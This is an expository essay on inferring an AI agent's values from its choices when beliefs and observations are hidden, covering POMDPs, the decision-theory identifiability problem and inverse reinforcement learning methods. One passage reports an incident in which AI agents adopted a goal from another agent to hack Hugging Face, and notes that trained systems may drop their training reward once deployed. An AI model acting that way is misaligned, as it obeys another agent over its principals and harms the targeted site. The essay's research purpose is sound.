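# Inferring an AI system's values from its choices when its environment is partly hidden

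## What is hidden, and from whom

An agent's choices depend on what it wants and what it believes, and an outside observer sees neither. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists have all worked on inferring what an agent wants from its choices. In machine learning, this is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, which is a rule for scoring what happens, while the inverse problem is to find the reward function from the behaviour. Most early methods assume that the agent sees everything that matters in its environment and that whoever studies the agent sees it too. Both assumptions are doubtful for an AI system that works from log files, test reports and web pages.

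Suppose a software agent reviews proposed code changes and either ships or holds each one. It cannot see whether a change contains a fault, only whether the automated tests passed. Shipping a good change is worth B to the agent, shipping a faulty one is worth −L, and holding is worth 0. An observer with a record of the agent's decisions wants to learn the ratio L/B, which measures how bad shipping a faulty change is for the agent relative to how good shipping a sound one is. The observer cannot learn B and L separately, because doubling both changes no decision. Utility functions in general have this property. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, restated in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), fixes a utility function only up to stretching and shifting the scale.

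### Terms and notation

The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts on observations without seeing the underlying state. The notation here is close to Levine's.

- State, s: the full condition of the environment at one moment. In the example, s is good or faulty.
- Observation, x: what the agent receives from the environment, a partial or noisy sign of the state. In the example, x is pass or fail.
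- Action, a: ship or hold.
- World model, (p, T): the agent's account of how likely each state is at the start, p(s), how states produce observations, p(x | s), and how actions change states, T(s′ | s, a).
- Belief, q(s): the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states, given what it has observed.
- Policy, π(a | h): the rule that maps the history h, everything the agent has seen and done so far, to its next action or to probabilities of actions.
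- Values, u: the utility or reward function that the agent's choices serve. In the example, u is B for shipping a good change, −L for shipping a faulty one and 0 for holding.
- POMDP, (S, A, X, p, T, u): the sets of states, actions and observations, with the p and T that really govern the environment, and the values.

The environment has its own p and T, and the agent's world model may differ from them. An agent is grounded in an environment when its beliefs about the effects of its actions there are correct. Calling the agent's function its "values" does not imply that anybody gave it that function. Levine accepts the objection that only operators have goals when the software is a calculator or compiler, but notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what the agent was trying to do.

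Beliefs move by Bayes's rule. Suppose that one change in five is faulty, that good changes pass the tests 90% of the time, and that faulty ones slip through 30% of the time. The agent knows all this, and the tests pass. Its belief that the change is faulty becomes

q(faulty) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 = 1/13, or about 8%.

The same calculation is easier with odds. Before the tests, the odds of good to faulty are 4 to 1. A good change is three times as likely as a faulty one to pass, so a pass raises the odds to 12 to 1. A faulty change is seven times as likely as a good one to fail, so a fail lowers the odds to 4 to 7, or a 64% chance of a fault.

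An agent that maximises expected utility ships when q(good) × B exceeds q(faulty) × L, which means L/B is below the odds q(good)/q(faulty). It ships after a pass if L/B is below 12, but after a fail only if L/B is below 4/7. Regret measures how much worse an agent does than the best policy would. If L equals B, an agent that ships after a fail has an average regret of 3/11 of B each time.

If the agent can rerun the tests, and the reruns are independent, it goes on multiplying. Two passes give odds of 36 to 1. A pass and a fail give 12/7, in whichever order they came. The belief therefore holds everything in the history that bears on the decision, and Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, rely on this property. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, but one can rewrite a policy as a map from beliefs to actions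 and lose nothing. Where actions change the state, the agent also has to carry its belief forward through T before it takes in the next observation:

q′(s′) ∝ p(x | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) q(s).

### Where the inverse problem came from

Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace the idea of inverse reinforcement learning to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. Russell (1998) gave the problem its name and modern statement in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. As Choi and Kim quote that statement, the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of "the sensory inputs to the agent", and a model of the physical environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement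 Learning*, then supplied algorithms for agents that see the full state.

Russell's statement assumes that the observer has the agent's inputs, which an outsider may never see, and a model of the environment, which helps only so far as the agent's own world model agrees with it. Later work mostly kept the second assumption. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical treatment of when one can ascribe goals and beliefs to a system, reviews the field and finds that existing methods generally take information about the environment as given, either as a transition rule or as sample trajectories. A few need much less, but none of the methods it reviews tries to infer the agent's whole mental state from its policy alone.

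### The agent cannot see the state

Suppose the agent ships a change that later turns out to be faulty. An observer who looks only at the outcome, and assumes the agent knew about the fault, will conclude that the agent doesn't count faults as a loss, because an agent that knew would prefer shipping to holding only if L were zero or less. But the agent had seen a pass and put the probability of a fault at 1 in 13, so its L could be nearly twelve times its B. With the numbers above, an agent that ships on every pass will ship a faulty change in 6 of every 100 reviews, whatever its L.

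An agent that ships a faulty change may not care about faults, or it may care a good deal and have been unlucky. To tell which, the observer has to judge the choice against what the agent believed at the time, not against the true state. Choi and Kim criticise the older methods for assuming an omniscient agent. They say this assumption is often too strong in practice, since even an expert may be acting optimally with limited senses.

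### The observer cannot see what the agent saw

Now suppose the observer sees that the agent held a change but doesn't see the test report. Holding after failed tests is ordinary prudence and implies only that L/B is at least 4/7, while holding after passed tests implies that L/B is at least 12, which indicates a far more cautious agent. Without knowing the test result, the observer can conclude only that L/B is at least 4/7.

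Osa and colleagues describe a robot learning a movement from a person who goes round an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not pick up. The robot learns the detour too, and makes it even when there is nothing to avoid. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe how the difficulty grew as researchers moved from chess to poker to robot soccer. Everyone sees the whole board in chess, but poker players act on private cards, which anyone modelling them must allow for. In robot soccer, the observer may have to infer even the actions, such as a pass, from the way the ball moved.

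Missing observations also make a perfectly consistent agent look erratic. An agent that ships on every pass and holds on every fail will ship 78% of changes, and to an observer without the test reports this looks like the toss of a weighted coin. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, their own version of the inverse problem, build on this point. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the agent in these models always takes its best action, but takes it partly in response to things it can see and the observer cannot. If the unseen part follows a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the agent's choices follow the formula

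π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / σ),

where Q is the expected value of the action and σ sets how noisy the choices look. An agent that fits this formula is called Boltzmann-rational: it chooses better actions more often, and seldom makes expensive mistakes. Machine-learning researchers reached the identical formula by supposing that the agent has a taste for randomness in itself. Choice frequencies alone cannot show which story is right. In one the apparent noise is information the observer lacks, and in the other it belongs to the agent.

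### The observer cannot see the agent's world model

Even if the observer has the test reports, the agent's decisions, and the later discovery of which changes were faulty, the observer still doesn't know what the agent takes a passing test to mean.

An agent whose world model has the tests catching 99% of faults will come out of a pass with odds of 360 to 1, where the true figure is 12. It will ship even if it counts a fault as 300 times worse than a good change is good. An agent whose world model treats the tests as worthless stays at 4 to 1 after a pass, and will hold once L/B exceeds 4. Shipping after a pass can thus come from a mild dislike of faults with an accurate view of the tests, or from a horror of faults with too much faith in them. (How far beliefs and values can stand in for one another in this way is a question of its own.)

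Researchers have usually closed this gap with an assumption. The standard one in economics is "rational expectations", which says that the agent's beliefs about what follows from its actions match the real probabilities, so the agent is grounded. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) makes a weaker assumption, that agents know the basic structure of the task but not its parameters, and its method infers what they believe. The paper tests this method on simulated agents that catch fireflies in virtual reality.

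An observer who already knows an agent's values can use its choices to infer its beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that took this approach. Servers clearly want to win the game, so the researchers could estimate what the servers believed about where to aim, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs. Few AI systems have a goal that clear. An observer with access to the system can also intervene, setting a variable in the environment from outside while leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, the observer could plant faults in half of all changes and tell the agent so.

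### One answer or a set of answers

Even with nothing hidden, behaviour rarely determines an agent's values. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell observed in 1998 that the problem has no unique solution even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell formalised the condition a reward function must meet for the observed policy to be optimal, which is that no departure from the policy may do better. Infinitely many functions meet this condition. They always include the function that gives zero reward everywhere, because it makes all policies equally good.

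The observer can report the identified set or add a rule that picks one member of it. The identified set is all the values, or all the pairs of values and world model, that fit the observed choices equally well. For an agent that ships on every pass and holds on every fail, and whose world model is accurate, the set (leaving out the zero function) is every L/B from 4/7 to 12. Ng and Russell described the set and then proposed choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its rivals. Choi and Kim's version of this rule returns L = B when applied to the ship-or-hold agent at its two beliefs, with the same cap on B and L.

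The agent's record doesn't favour a ratio of 1 over a ratio of 10, but the two can lead to different choices in new circumstances. Suppose the agent reviews changes from a new team, half of whose work is faulty. A pass then leaves the odds that a change is sound at only 3 to 1, so an agent with a ratio of 1 would ship it and one with a ratio of 10 would hold it. An observer who had settled on a ratio of 1 would predict shipping with unjustified confidence, while one who had kept the whole set of possible ratios would know that the choice can't be predicted from the record. The set still allows firm predictions in other cases. For a careful team with one faulty change in 21, a pass raises the odds to 60 to 1, and an agent with any ratio in the set would ship.

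The size of the set depends on what the observer assumes about how values lead to choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that any such inference needs a behavioural model of this link, and that the true link is very complex in humans. If the agent in the example is Boltzmann-rational instead of a perfect maximiser, and the observer knows exactly how often it ships after a pass and after a fail, those two frequencies give two equations, and the range from 4/7 to 12 shrinks to a single ratio. Most of this narrowing comes from the assumption that the agent is Boltzmann-rational. If that assumption is wrong, the ratio is wrong too, and the agent's record may give no sign of the error.

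### Why it matters for AI systems

Levine points out that a modern AI system learns its world model in training rather than having engineers write it. One cannot infer the system's values from the training set-up either, because a system trained to maximise a given reward often does not pursue that reward once deployed, especially when conditions differ from those of training. Levine also cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent rather than a human.

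A harmful act can therefore come from a bad goal or from wrong information about the environment. In Levine's example, a delivery drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. But even a drone whose goal is to deliver pizza is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic.

This matters in practice because the remedies differ. Two agents might both ship on every pass and hold on every fail. One has an accurate world model and a ratio L/B of 2. The other has a ratio of 20 and believes that the tests catch 99% of faults. Their records are identical, including the faulty changes they let through. If both agents are then told the true figure, 70%, the second agent's odds after a pass fall from 360 to 12. That is below its ratio of 20, so a single pass is no longer enough for it to ship. The first agent already knew the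 figure and behaves as before.

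## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from values

The two reviewing agents make the same choices only because both their ratios fall between the relevant thresholds. An observer who could make faults more harmful would soon see them choose differently. But for any agent that maximises expected utility, one can construct another with different beliefs and different values that makes the same choices whatever the stakes.

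### Trading probability against utility

An expected-utility maximiser scores each action a by

V(a) = Σₛ p(s) u(a, s),

where p(s) is the probability it assigns to state s, and u(a, s) is the value of taking action a in that state. Take any other belief q that gives positive probability to the same states, and define new values

u′(a, s) = u(a, s) × p(s) / q(s).

Then q(s) u′(a, s) equals p(s) u(a, s) in every state, so each action's score is unchanged. An agent with belief q and values u′ therefore makes the same choices as an agent with belief p and values u.

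Suppose a fault-averse agent puts the chance of a fault at 10%, with a gain of B = 1 from shipping without a fault and a loss of L = 5 from a fault. Shipping is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to it. A pessimistic agent puts the chance at 50%, with B = 1.8 and L = 1, so shipping is worth 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4. Holding is worth 0 to both, so both ship. If the observer triples the loss from a fault, shipping drops to −0.6 for both, and both hold.

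The choices determine only the product of probability and utility in each state, which here is 0.9 for a good change and 0.5 for a faulty one. The ratio L/B is 5 for the fault-averse agent and 5/9 for the pessimist, and any other positive ratio would also fit the choices, given a suitable belief. The choices do determine the sign of the utility in each state. Because p(s)/q(s) is always positive, no change of belief can turn an agent that dislikes shipping faults into one that likes it.

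More evidence doesn't help distinguish the two agents if they interpret it the same way. For each state, Bayes's rule multiplies both agents' products by the same number, p(x | s), and then divides by the probability of the observation. That divisor differs between the agents (the fault-averse one expects 84% of changes to pass the tests, the pessimist 60%), but it is the same for shipping and holding, so it never changes which action either agent prefers.

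| | Fault-averse agent | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault before tests | 10% | 50% |
| L/B | 5 | 5/9 |
| Value of shipping before tests | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Value of shipping after a pass | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Value of shipping after a fail | −1.63 | −0.65 |

Further tests, bug reports and code audits do not break the tie, for the same reason. Telling an agent the true quality of the tests could separate the two agents at the end of the last section because they disagreed about what a pass meant.

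How often an agent makes each choice can sometimes reveal more. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows that choice frequencies under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other, identify both beliefs and utilities. A single treatment is enough if the observer knows how states produce signals. In the example, both agents ship on a pass, so a shipping rate of 84% fits the fault-averse agent's expectations and not the pessimist's. This inference works only if passes arrive as often as the agent expects. If the agent is wrong about how common faults are, the 84% reflects the code and is weak evidence of what the agent believes. A UC Irvine talk announcement, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), lists two assumptions of the theory, that the agent is Bayesian and that signals change its beliefs but not its tastes. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief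 identification by proxy*, adds that the method needs many independent observations, which nobody can collect for a one-off event such as the next presidential election.

### Ramsey's coin and Savage's bets

Decision theorists have long known about this difficulty. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, wanted to measure the strength of a person's belief by how far the person would act on it. The old method was to offer bets and find the lowest odds the person would accept. Ramsey thought this method was basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound means less to the rich, some people enjoy or dislike betting, and offering a bet may change the person's opinion. Ramsey compared the problem to separating two forces that act together.

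Ramsey's solution was to measure utility first. It needs a proposition whose truth makes no difference to the person in itself, which Ramsey called "ethically neutral". A coin toss will serve. If someone prefers outcome α to outcome β, yet is indifferent between "α on heads, β on tails" and the reverse, Ramsey takes that person to believe in heads to degree one half. The coin can then compare differences in value. Indifference between "α on heads, δ on tails" and "β on heads, γ on tails" means that α exceeds β by as much as γ exceeds δ. Repeating this gives a numerical scale of value. Finally, if the person is indifferent between α for certain and a gamble that yields β if some proposition is true and γ if it is false, the degree of belief in that proposition is

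(α − γ) / (β − γ).

For the fault-averse agent, shipping is as good as a sure 0.4, so the formula gives its belief that the change is good as (0.4 + 5)/(1 + 5) = 0.9. With the pessimist's utilities, it gives (0.4 + 1)/(1.8 + 1) = 0.5. The formula returns whichever belief fits the utilities put into it, so the inferred belief is reliable only if those utilities were measured correctly with the coin.

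*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) argues that a person who is indifferent between winning a prize on heads and winning the same prize on tails may not believe the coin is fair. The person could instead give heads a probability of one third and value every outcome twice as much if the coin lands heads. To rule this out, we have to assume that how the coin lands doesn't change the value of any outcome, and no choice between bets can establish that.

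Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard one in economics, starts from choices between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Someone who prefers a bet paying $100 if it rains to one paying $100 if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. This inference requires that $100 be worth the same to them in rain as in snow. One of Savage's axioms requires that a person's ranking of such bets not depend on the size of the prize. From this and the other axioms, Savage derived a single probability for each event and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of scale.

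The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection with Savage in a private letter, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Baccelli (2015) works through Aumann's case in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. A man's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her, and someone wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to live. But he may have little use for money without her. If he thinks the chances are even and values money twice as much if she lives, he will bet like a man who gives her two chances in three and values money the same either way.

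An observer can detect some forms of this dependence from choices. Suppose the husband would become more cautious as a widower, so that a sum x would be worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. Baccelli shows that with a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event of probability 10% in which she lives than on her death, which he considers 50% likely. With a prize of 9, his preference reverses, which violates Savage's axiom. An observer could not detect a constant multiplier this way, because the resulting choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Tsakas states the general point that even a complete record of someone's preferences between acts is consistent with infinitely many pairs of belief and utility.

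Savage's probability is therefore unique only if we assume that utility does not depend on the state. Edi Karni (quoted in Baccelli) calls this assumption a convention that the axioms do not imply and that has no effect on choices. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas).

### Attempts to do better

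In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and David Schmeidler rebuild Savage's framework with utilities that may depend on events. The resulting probabilities are not unique, and the paper offers an economic argument for selecting one of them. In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, they recover a unique probability, at least across the states in which the agent cares which prize it gets. (If the agent is indifferent to every prize in a state, its bets can't reveal how likely it thinks that state is.) According to Baccelli, this requires preferences that extend beyond choices. The observer must know how the agent would rank options under hypothetical probabilities, including some that no one could actually offer. Baccelli thinks any complete solution has to meet this requirement.

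Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker took another course in the 1960s. In their theory both probability and value attach to propositions, such as "a faulty change ships", and the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. Nothing in it requires a consequence to be worth the same in every state. The uniqueness result is correspondingly weaker. If P and V fit someone's preferences, then so do

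P′ = P × (cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d),

for any constants that keep the probabilities positive and summing to one and that preserve the order of preference. The probability of a proposition may rise or fall with how desirable it is. Given that the agent ships, the fault-averse agent turns into the pessimist by exactly this formula, with a = 1, b = 0, c = −20/27 and d = 35/27. The freedom is narrower than in Savage's setting without state-independence, because two equally desirable possibilities must keep their relative probabilities. It disappears altogether if values have no upper or lower limit, since cV + d would then turn negative somewhere unless c were zero. Jeffrey and Bolker also need preferences over propositions the agent cannot choose between, such as whether the code was sound to begin with.

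An agent's influence over the states may help too. If a reviewer can repair code as well as judge it, its probabilities vary with its actions, and one fixed reweighting of utilities will rarely reproduce every action's score. Jacques Drèze developed this idea, and many in the field came to think it was the only way to identify beliefs from choices alone. Baccelli's 2019 paper disputes that, showing that choices can also reveal the beliefs of some agents who have no influence over the states and do not maximise ordinary expected utility. Both results assume that how utility depends on the state does not vary with the action. Even under that assumption, choices alone cannot identify the beliefs of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with no influence over the states.

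### If the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues its values competently, given its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error, including its false beliefs. A planner φ and a reward function R are compatible with the observed policy π when φ(R) = π.

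Even if an observer knows the environment and the agent's entire policy π, so that further watching would add nothing, every reward function is compatible with that policy. The proof uses a planner φ that ignores whatever reward function it is given and always produces π. Whatever a helper does to serve the agent's reward function on this evidence, some compatible reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

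Applied to an agent that ships on a pass and holds on a fail, Armstrong and Mindermann's three "degenerate" pairs are as follows.

- The agent has no values, and its planner is the fixed rule "ship on a pass, hold on a fail".
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. This agent is fully anti-rational. It hates everything it does and always picks the worst option.

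The same trick works on any sensible account of an agent. If the sign of the agent's reward function is reversed and its planner reverses it back, the behaviour is unchanged. A reviewer that wants sound code and usually gets it becomes one that wants faulty code and is reliably bad at getting it. If the observer can't assume the agent is rational, the agent's choices no longer show even whether it likes or dislikes shipping faults.

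A preference for simple explanations does not rule out these stories, absurd as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The sign-reversed version of the true pair is also about as simple as the true one.

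These results hold for programming languages that can briefly express the few operations involved. One could rig a language so that the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair, but only by knowing the true pair in advance.

The argument also requires the true pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture and support qualitatively. A faithful account of a person has to state the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even in one person from one day to the next, so a description of behaviour alone does not contain them. This part of the argument is about humans, and it is weaker for an artificial agent whose planner is a short piece of search code, because that agent's true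 pair might be nearly as short as the degenerate ones. The sign reversal still applies to that agent, since it adds only a couple of minus signs to the true pair.

### Replies to the impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

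Suppose the observer assumes that the agent does better by its own values than it would by acting at random. This fairly weak assumption excludes the agent with no values, the anti-rational agent and the reviewer that secretly wants faults. It doesn't exclude the agent that gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, because that agent does perfectly by its own values. To exclude that agent, the observer has to restrict the reward function, for instance by letting it depend on whether a faulty change ships but not on the contents of the test report.

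Researchers can also use what they know about the planner's structure. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that builds in particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overweight the near future, and estimates them together with the preferences. This corrects only for the biases it includes. The usual assumption of Boltzmann rationality is more restrictive, and it fails when the agent repeats the same mistake, because the method treats a repeated choice as a preferred one. Armstrong and Mindermann call an intermediate approach promising, which starts with a flexible planner close to Boltzmann-rational and lets it adapt to the agent's systematic errors. They also warn that a wrong model of someone's reward function can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

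### Goals and beliefs from a policy alone

Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary and assumed the observer knew the environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* instead treats the system as ideally rational and asks which combinations of goals and beliefs would make its policy optimal. The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. The observer ascribes to the system an imagined environment that emits a success signal the system cannot see. The environment represents what the system believes, and the signal represents what it wants. An ascription is permissible if the system's policy maximizes the probability of at least one success.

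Every system has at least a trivial permissible ascription, because every policy is optimal if success is certain whatever the system does. A stricter test requires an ascription for which the observed policy is the only optimal one. The paper proves that such an ascription exists for exactly the deterministic policies, those that never randomise. The proof ascribes to the system a belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of success. For example, a reviewer that ships on a pass and holds on a fail can be ascribed the belief that shipping after a fail would ruin its chances. A thermostat can be ascribed the same kind of belief about turning on the heat when it normally wouldn't, so passing the test does not show that a system is an agent.

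Two permissible ascriptions of beliefs and values to the same policy can also be quite different in character. They differ more than in classical decision theory, where fairly simple transformations turn one equally good account into another.

The framework also shows that a system's goals can affect the beliefs its behaviour suggests. Suppose that only one success counts. Nine times in ten the system succeeds at once and enters environment X; otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell the two environments apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y, so the best policy is always to choose B. An observer inferring beliefs from this behaviour would conclude that the system was sure it was in Y, although the probability of Y is only 10%. The paper calls the corresponding rule of belief change "value-laden filtering", in which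 the system updates both on what it observes and on not having succeeded yet. The same policy also fits ordinary Bayesian updating if the goal is described differently, and the policy gives no reason to prefer either description.

None of this shows which ascription is best. The authors doubt that the belief in doom will often be a useful explanation, and they suspect that limits on memory and computation will help identify better ones, but they have only started to work on this. Levine draws the same general conclusion for AI agents, that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its world model from its behaviour without further assumptions, even in principle.

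### What breaks the tie

If the observer knows the agent's beliefs and assumes it is rational, the products of probability and value are enough to infer its relative values. Suppose the observer increases the loss from each fault and finds that the agent becomes indifferent between shipping a change and not shipping it when that loss is 1.8 times its normal size. Then the expected loss from faults is normally 1/1.8, or 5/9, of the expected gain from good changes. If the agent believes the odds of good to faulty are 9 to 1, L/B must be 5, and if it believes they are even, L/B must be 5/9. In richer environments, some ambiguity about the reward function remains even when the beliefs are known.

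Knowledge of the agent's values works in the other direction, and partial knowledge can be enough. Tsakas's method requires only some further fact, a "proxy", that the agent has no stake in once the state is settled. Suppose each change comes from team A or team B with equal probability, the agent knows this, and it cares whether code works but not who wrote it. The observer offers bets on the author that pay out only if the change is faulty. However much or little the agent values a prize in that event, the value is the same for both teams, so the bets reveal its belief about the author of a faulty change. Say it gives team A a 95% chance. Similar bets on good changes reveal a figure of 45%. If f is the agent's probability of a fault, then

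0.95f + 0.45(1 − f) = 0.5,

and f is 10%. An agent that thought half of all changes faulty could not hold the same three beliefs about authorship, because they would put team A's share at 70%. Tsakas compares the method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where one also swaps a doubtful assumption for one that is easier to defend.

The observer can also supply the probabilities. Suppose it tells both agents that a change comes from a batch in which 30% are faulty, and gives them no other information about the change. Shipping is now worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 to the fault-averse agent, which holds, and 0.7 × 1.8 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.96 to the pessimist, which ships. By varying the stated figure, the observer finds that the fault-averse agent stops shipping at one fault in six and the pessimist at nine in fourteen. From these thresholds it can calculate the ratio of the loss from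 a faulty change to the gain from a good one, which is 5 for the fault-averse agent and 5/9 for the pessimist. This method is convenient with language models, which can read the odds in a prompt, but it works only if the agent believes the stated figure. If the pessimist reads "one in six" but assumes nine in fourteen, it will stop shipping at the same point as the fault-averse agent, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it is equally averse to faults.

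## Estimating the values of an agent that sees only part of its environment

An observer can separate an agent's values from its beliefs by assuming that the agent knows how its environment works. The observer can then compute the agent's belief at every step by applying Bayes's rule to the agent's observations with the true probabilities, which leaves only the values to infer. Researchers began with this assumption when they extended inverse reinforcement learning to agents that cannot see the state, and the calculation was still hard. Later methods allow the agent to be wrong about its environment but need other assumptions instead.

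### Treating beliefs as states

So far the reviewing agent has only had to compare shipping with holding. Planning is harder when an action can also provide information. Suppose the agent may rerun the tests once, at a penalty of c. To decide whether to rerun them, the agent has to work out what it would believe and do after each possible result.

The standard solution is to treat the belief itself as the state. The agent always knows its own belief, and for any action the world model gives the probability of each observation and hence of each new belief. The value of being at belief q and acting well from then on is

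V(q) = maxₐ [ Σₛ q(s) u(a, s) + γ Σₓ P(x | q, a) V(qₐₓ) ],

where qₐₓ is the belief that follows action a and observation x, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The first sum is the immediate reward the agent expects, and the second is the value of wherever the action may take its beliefs.

Take an agent that ships after a pass and reruns the tests after a fail, then ships if the second run passes and holds if it fails. With the figures from before (one change in five is faulty, good changes pass 90% of the time and faulty ones 30%), the chance that a change is good after one fail is 4/11. Ignoring discounting, a rerun is worth

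(4/11 × 0.9)B − (7/11 × 0.3)L − c = (3.6B − 2.1L)/11 − c.

Holding is worth 0, and shipping at once is worth (4B − 7L)/11. The agent reran the tests, so the rerun must be at least as good as either:

c ≤ (3.6B − 2.1L)/11 and c ≤ (4.9L − 0.4B)/11.

If we set B = 1 and assume c isn't negative, the possible pairs of L and c form a triangle. L lies between 4/49 and 12/7, and c is at most 0.22. It can be that high only when L is 4/7, because the agent would then be indifferent between shipping and holding, which is when a second test result is worth most to it.

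Both conditions are linear in B, L and c. The conditions in larger problems are also linear, so the set of possible values is fairly easy to search once the observer has written them down. The difficulty is the number of conditions, which can be very large.

### Choi and Kim's method

Choi and Kim assume that the observer knows the whole POMDP except for the reward function, and that the agent acts optimally in it. The observer also has either the agent's complete policy or a record of its observations and actions. The complete policy may be available when, for example, engineers have written the rules of a spoken dialogue system by hand without stating what reward those rules serve.

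A complete policy is a finite-state controller, which is a diagram of nodes and arrows. Each node names an action and has an arrow to the next node for each possible observation. In the reviewing agent's controller, the "run the tests" node would have an arrow to "ship" for a pass and an arrow to "rerun" for a fail.

The policy is optimal only if, at every belief where the agent would use it, no other policy does better. This gives infinitely many conditions, because there are infinitely many beliefs and rival policies. Choi and Kim reduce the number of conditions in three ways. All three check only beliefs the agent reaches by following its policy, so a reward function can pass these checks without making the policy optimal at every belief.

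The most direct method compares each node with every policy that departs from it for one step and then returns to the original. With N nodes, A actions and Z possible observations, this takes N × A × N^Z comparisons. A theorem from the planning literature shows that if a controller isn't optimal, some new first step followed by the existing controller improves on it. There are only A × N^Z such steps, so checking them takes fewer comparisons. The method with the fewest comparisons uses a related result, the witness theorem, which lets the observer change only where a single observation leads. If the agent uses all its actions, this needs at most N² × Z comparisons.

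In a test problem called Heaven/Hell, an agent looks for heaven without knowing which of two places it is, and can visit a priest to find out. Its best policy has 18 nodes, and there are 11 possible observations. The direct method would generate about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ rival policies and the second method about 2.6 × 10¹⁴, too many for either to run. The witness theorem reduced the number to 3,260, and the method using it finished in about six seconds.

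Many reward functions still satisfy the conditions. Choi and Kim choose the one that maximises

(sum of margins between the observed policy and its rivals) − λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of all rewards),

with a cap on the size of any single reward. The second term favours functions that are zero nearly everywhere, and λ sets how strongly. Nothing in the agent's behaviour supports either preference.

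### What the method recovered

In Tiger, one of the five test problems, an agent faces two doors. Behind one is a reward of 10, and behind the other is a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. Before opening a door, the agent can listen, at a penalty of 1 each time, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If it has heard the tiger once, on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it has heard the tiger there twice, it is 97% sure, and the expected value rises to about 6.7. The agent therefore listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

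Choi and Kim's method gave listening a reward of zero. They then applied a transformation that leaves the best policy unchanged, to bring that reward back to −1. The resulting function gave −100 for opening the tiger's door and 5.68 for opening the correct door, whose true reward is 10. Despite that error, it leads to exactly the same behaviour as the true reward function. Another function, with the true rewards for both doors but 3.05 for listening, is numerically closer to the true one but leads to worse behaviour, worth 1.02 under the true rewards instead of 1.93. Choi and Kim therefore evaluate their method by computing the best policy for the inferred rewards and measuring how well it does under the true rewards, rather than by how close the two sets of rewards are.

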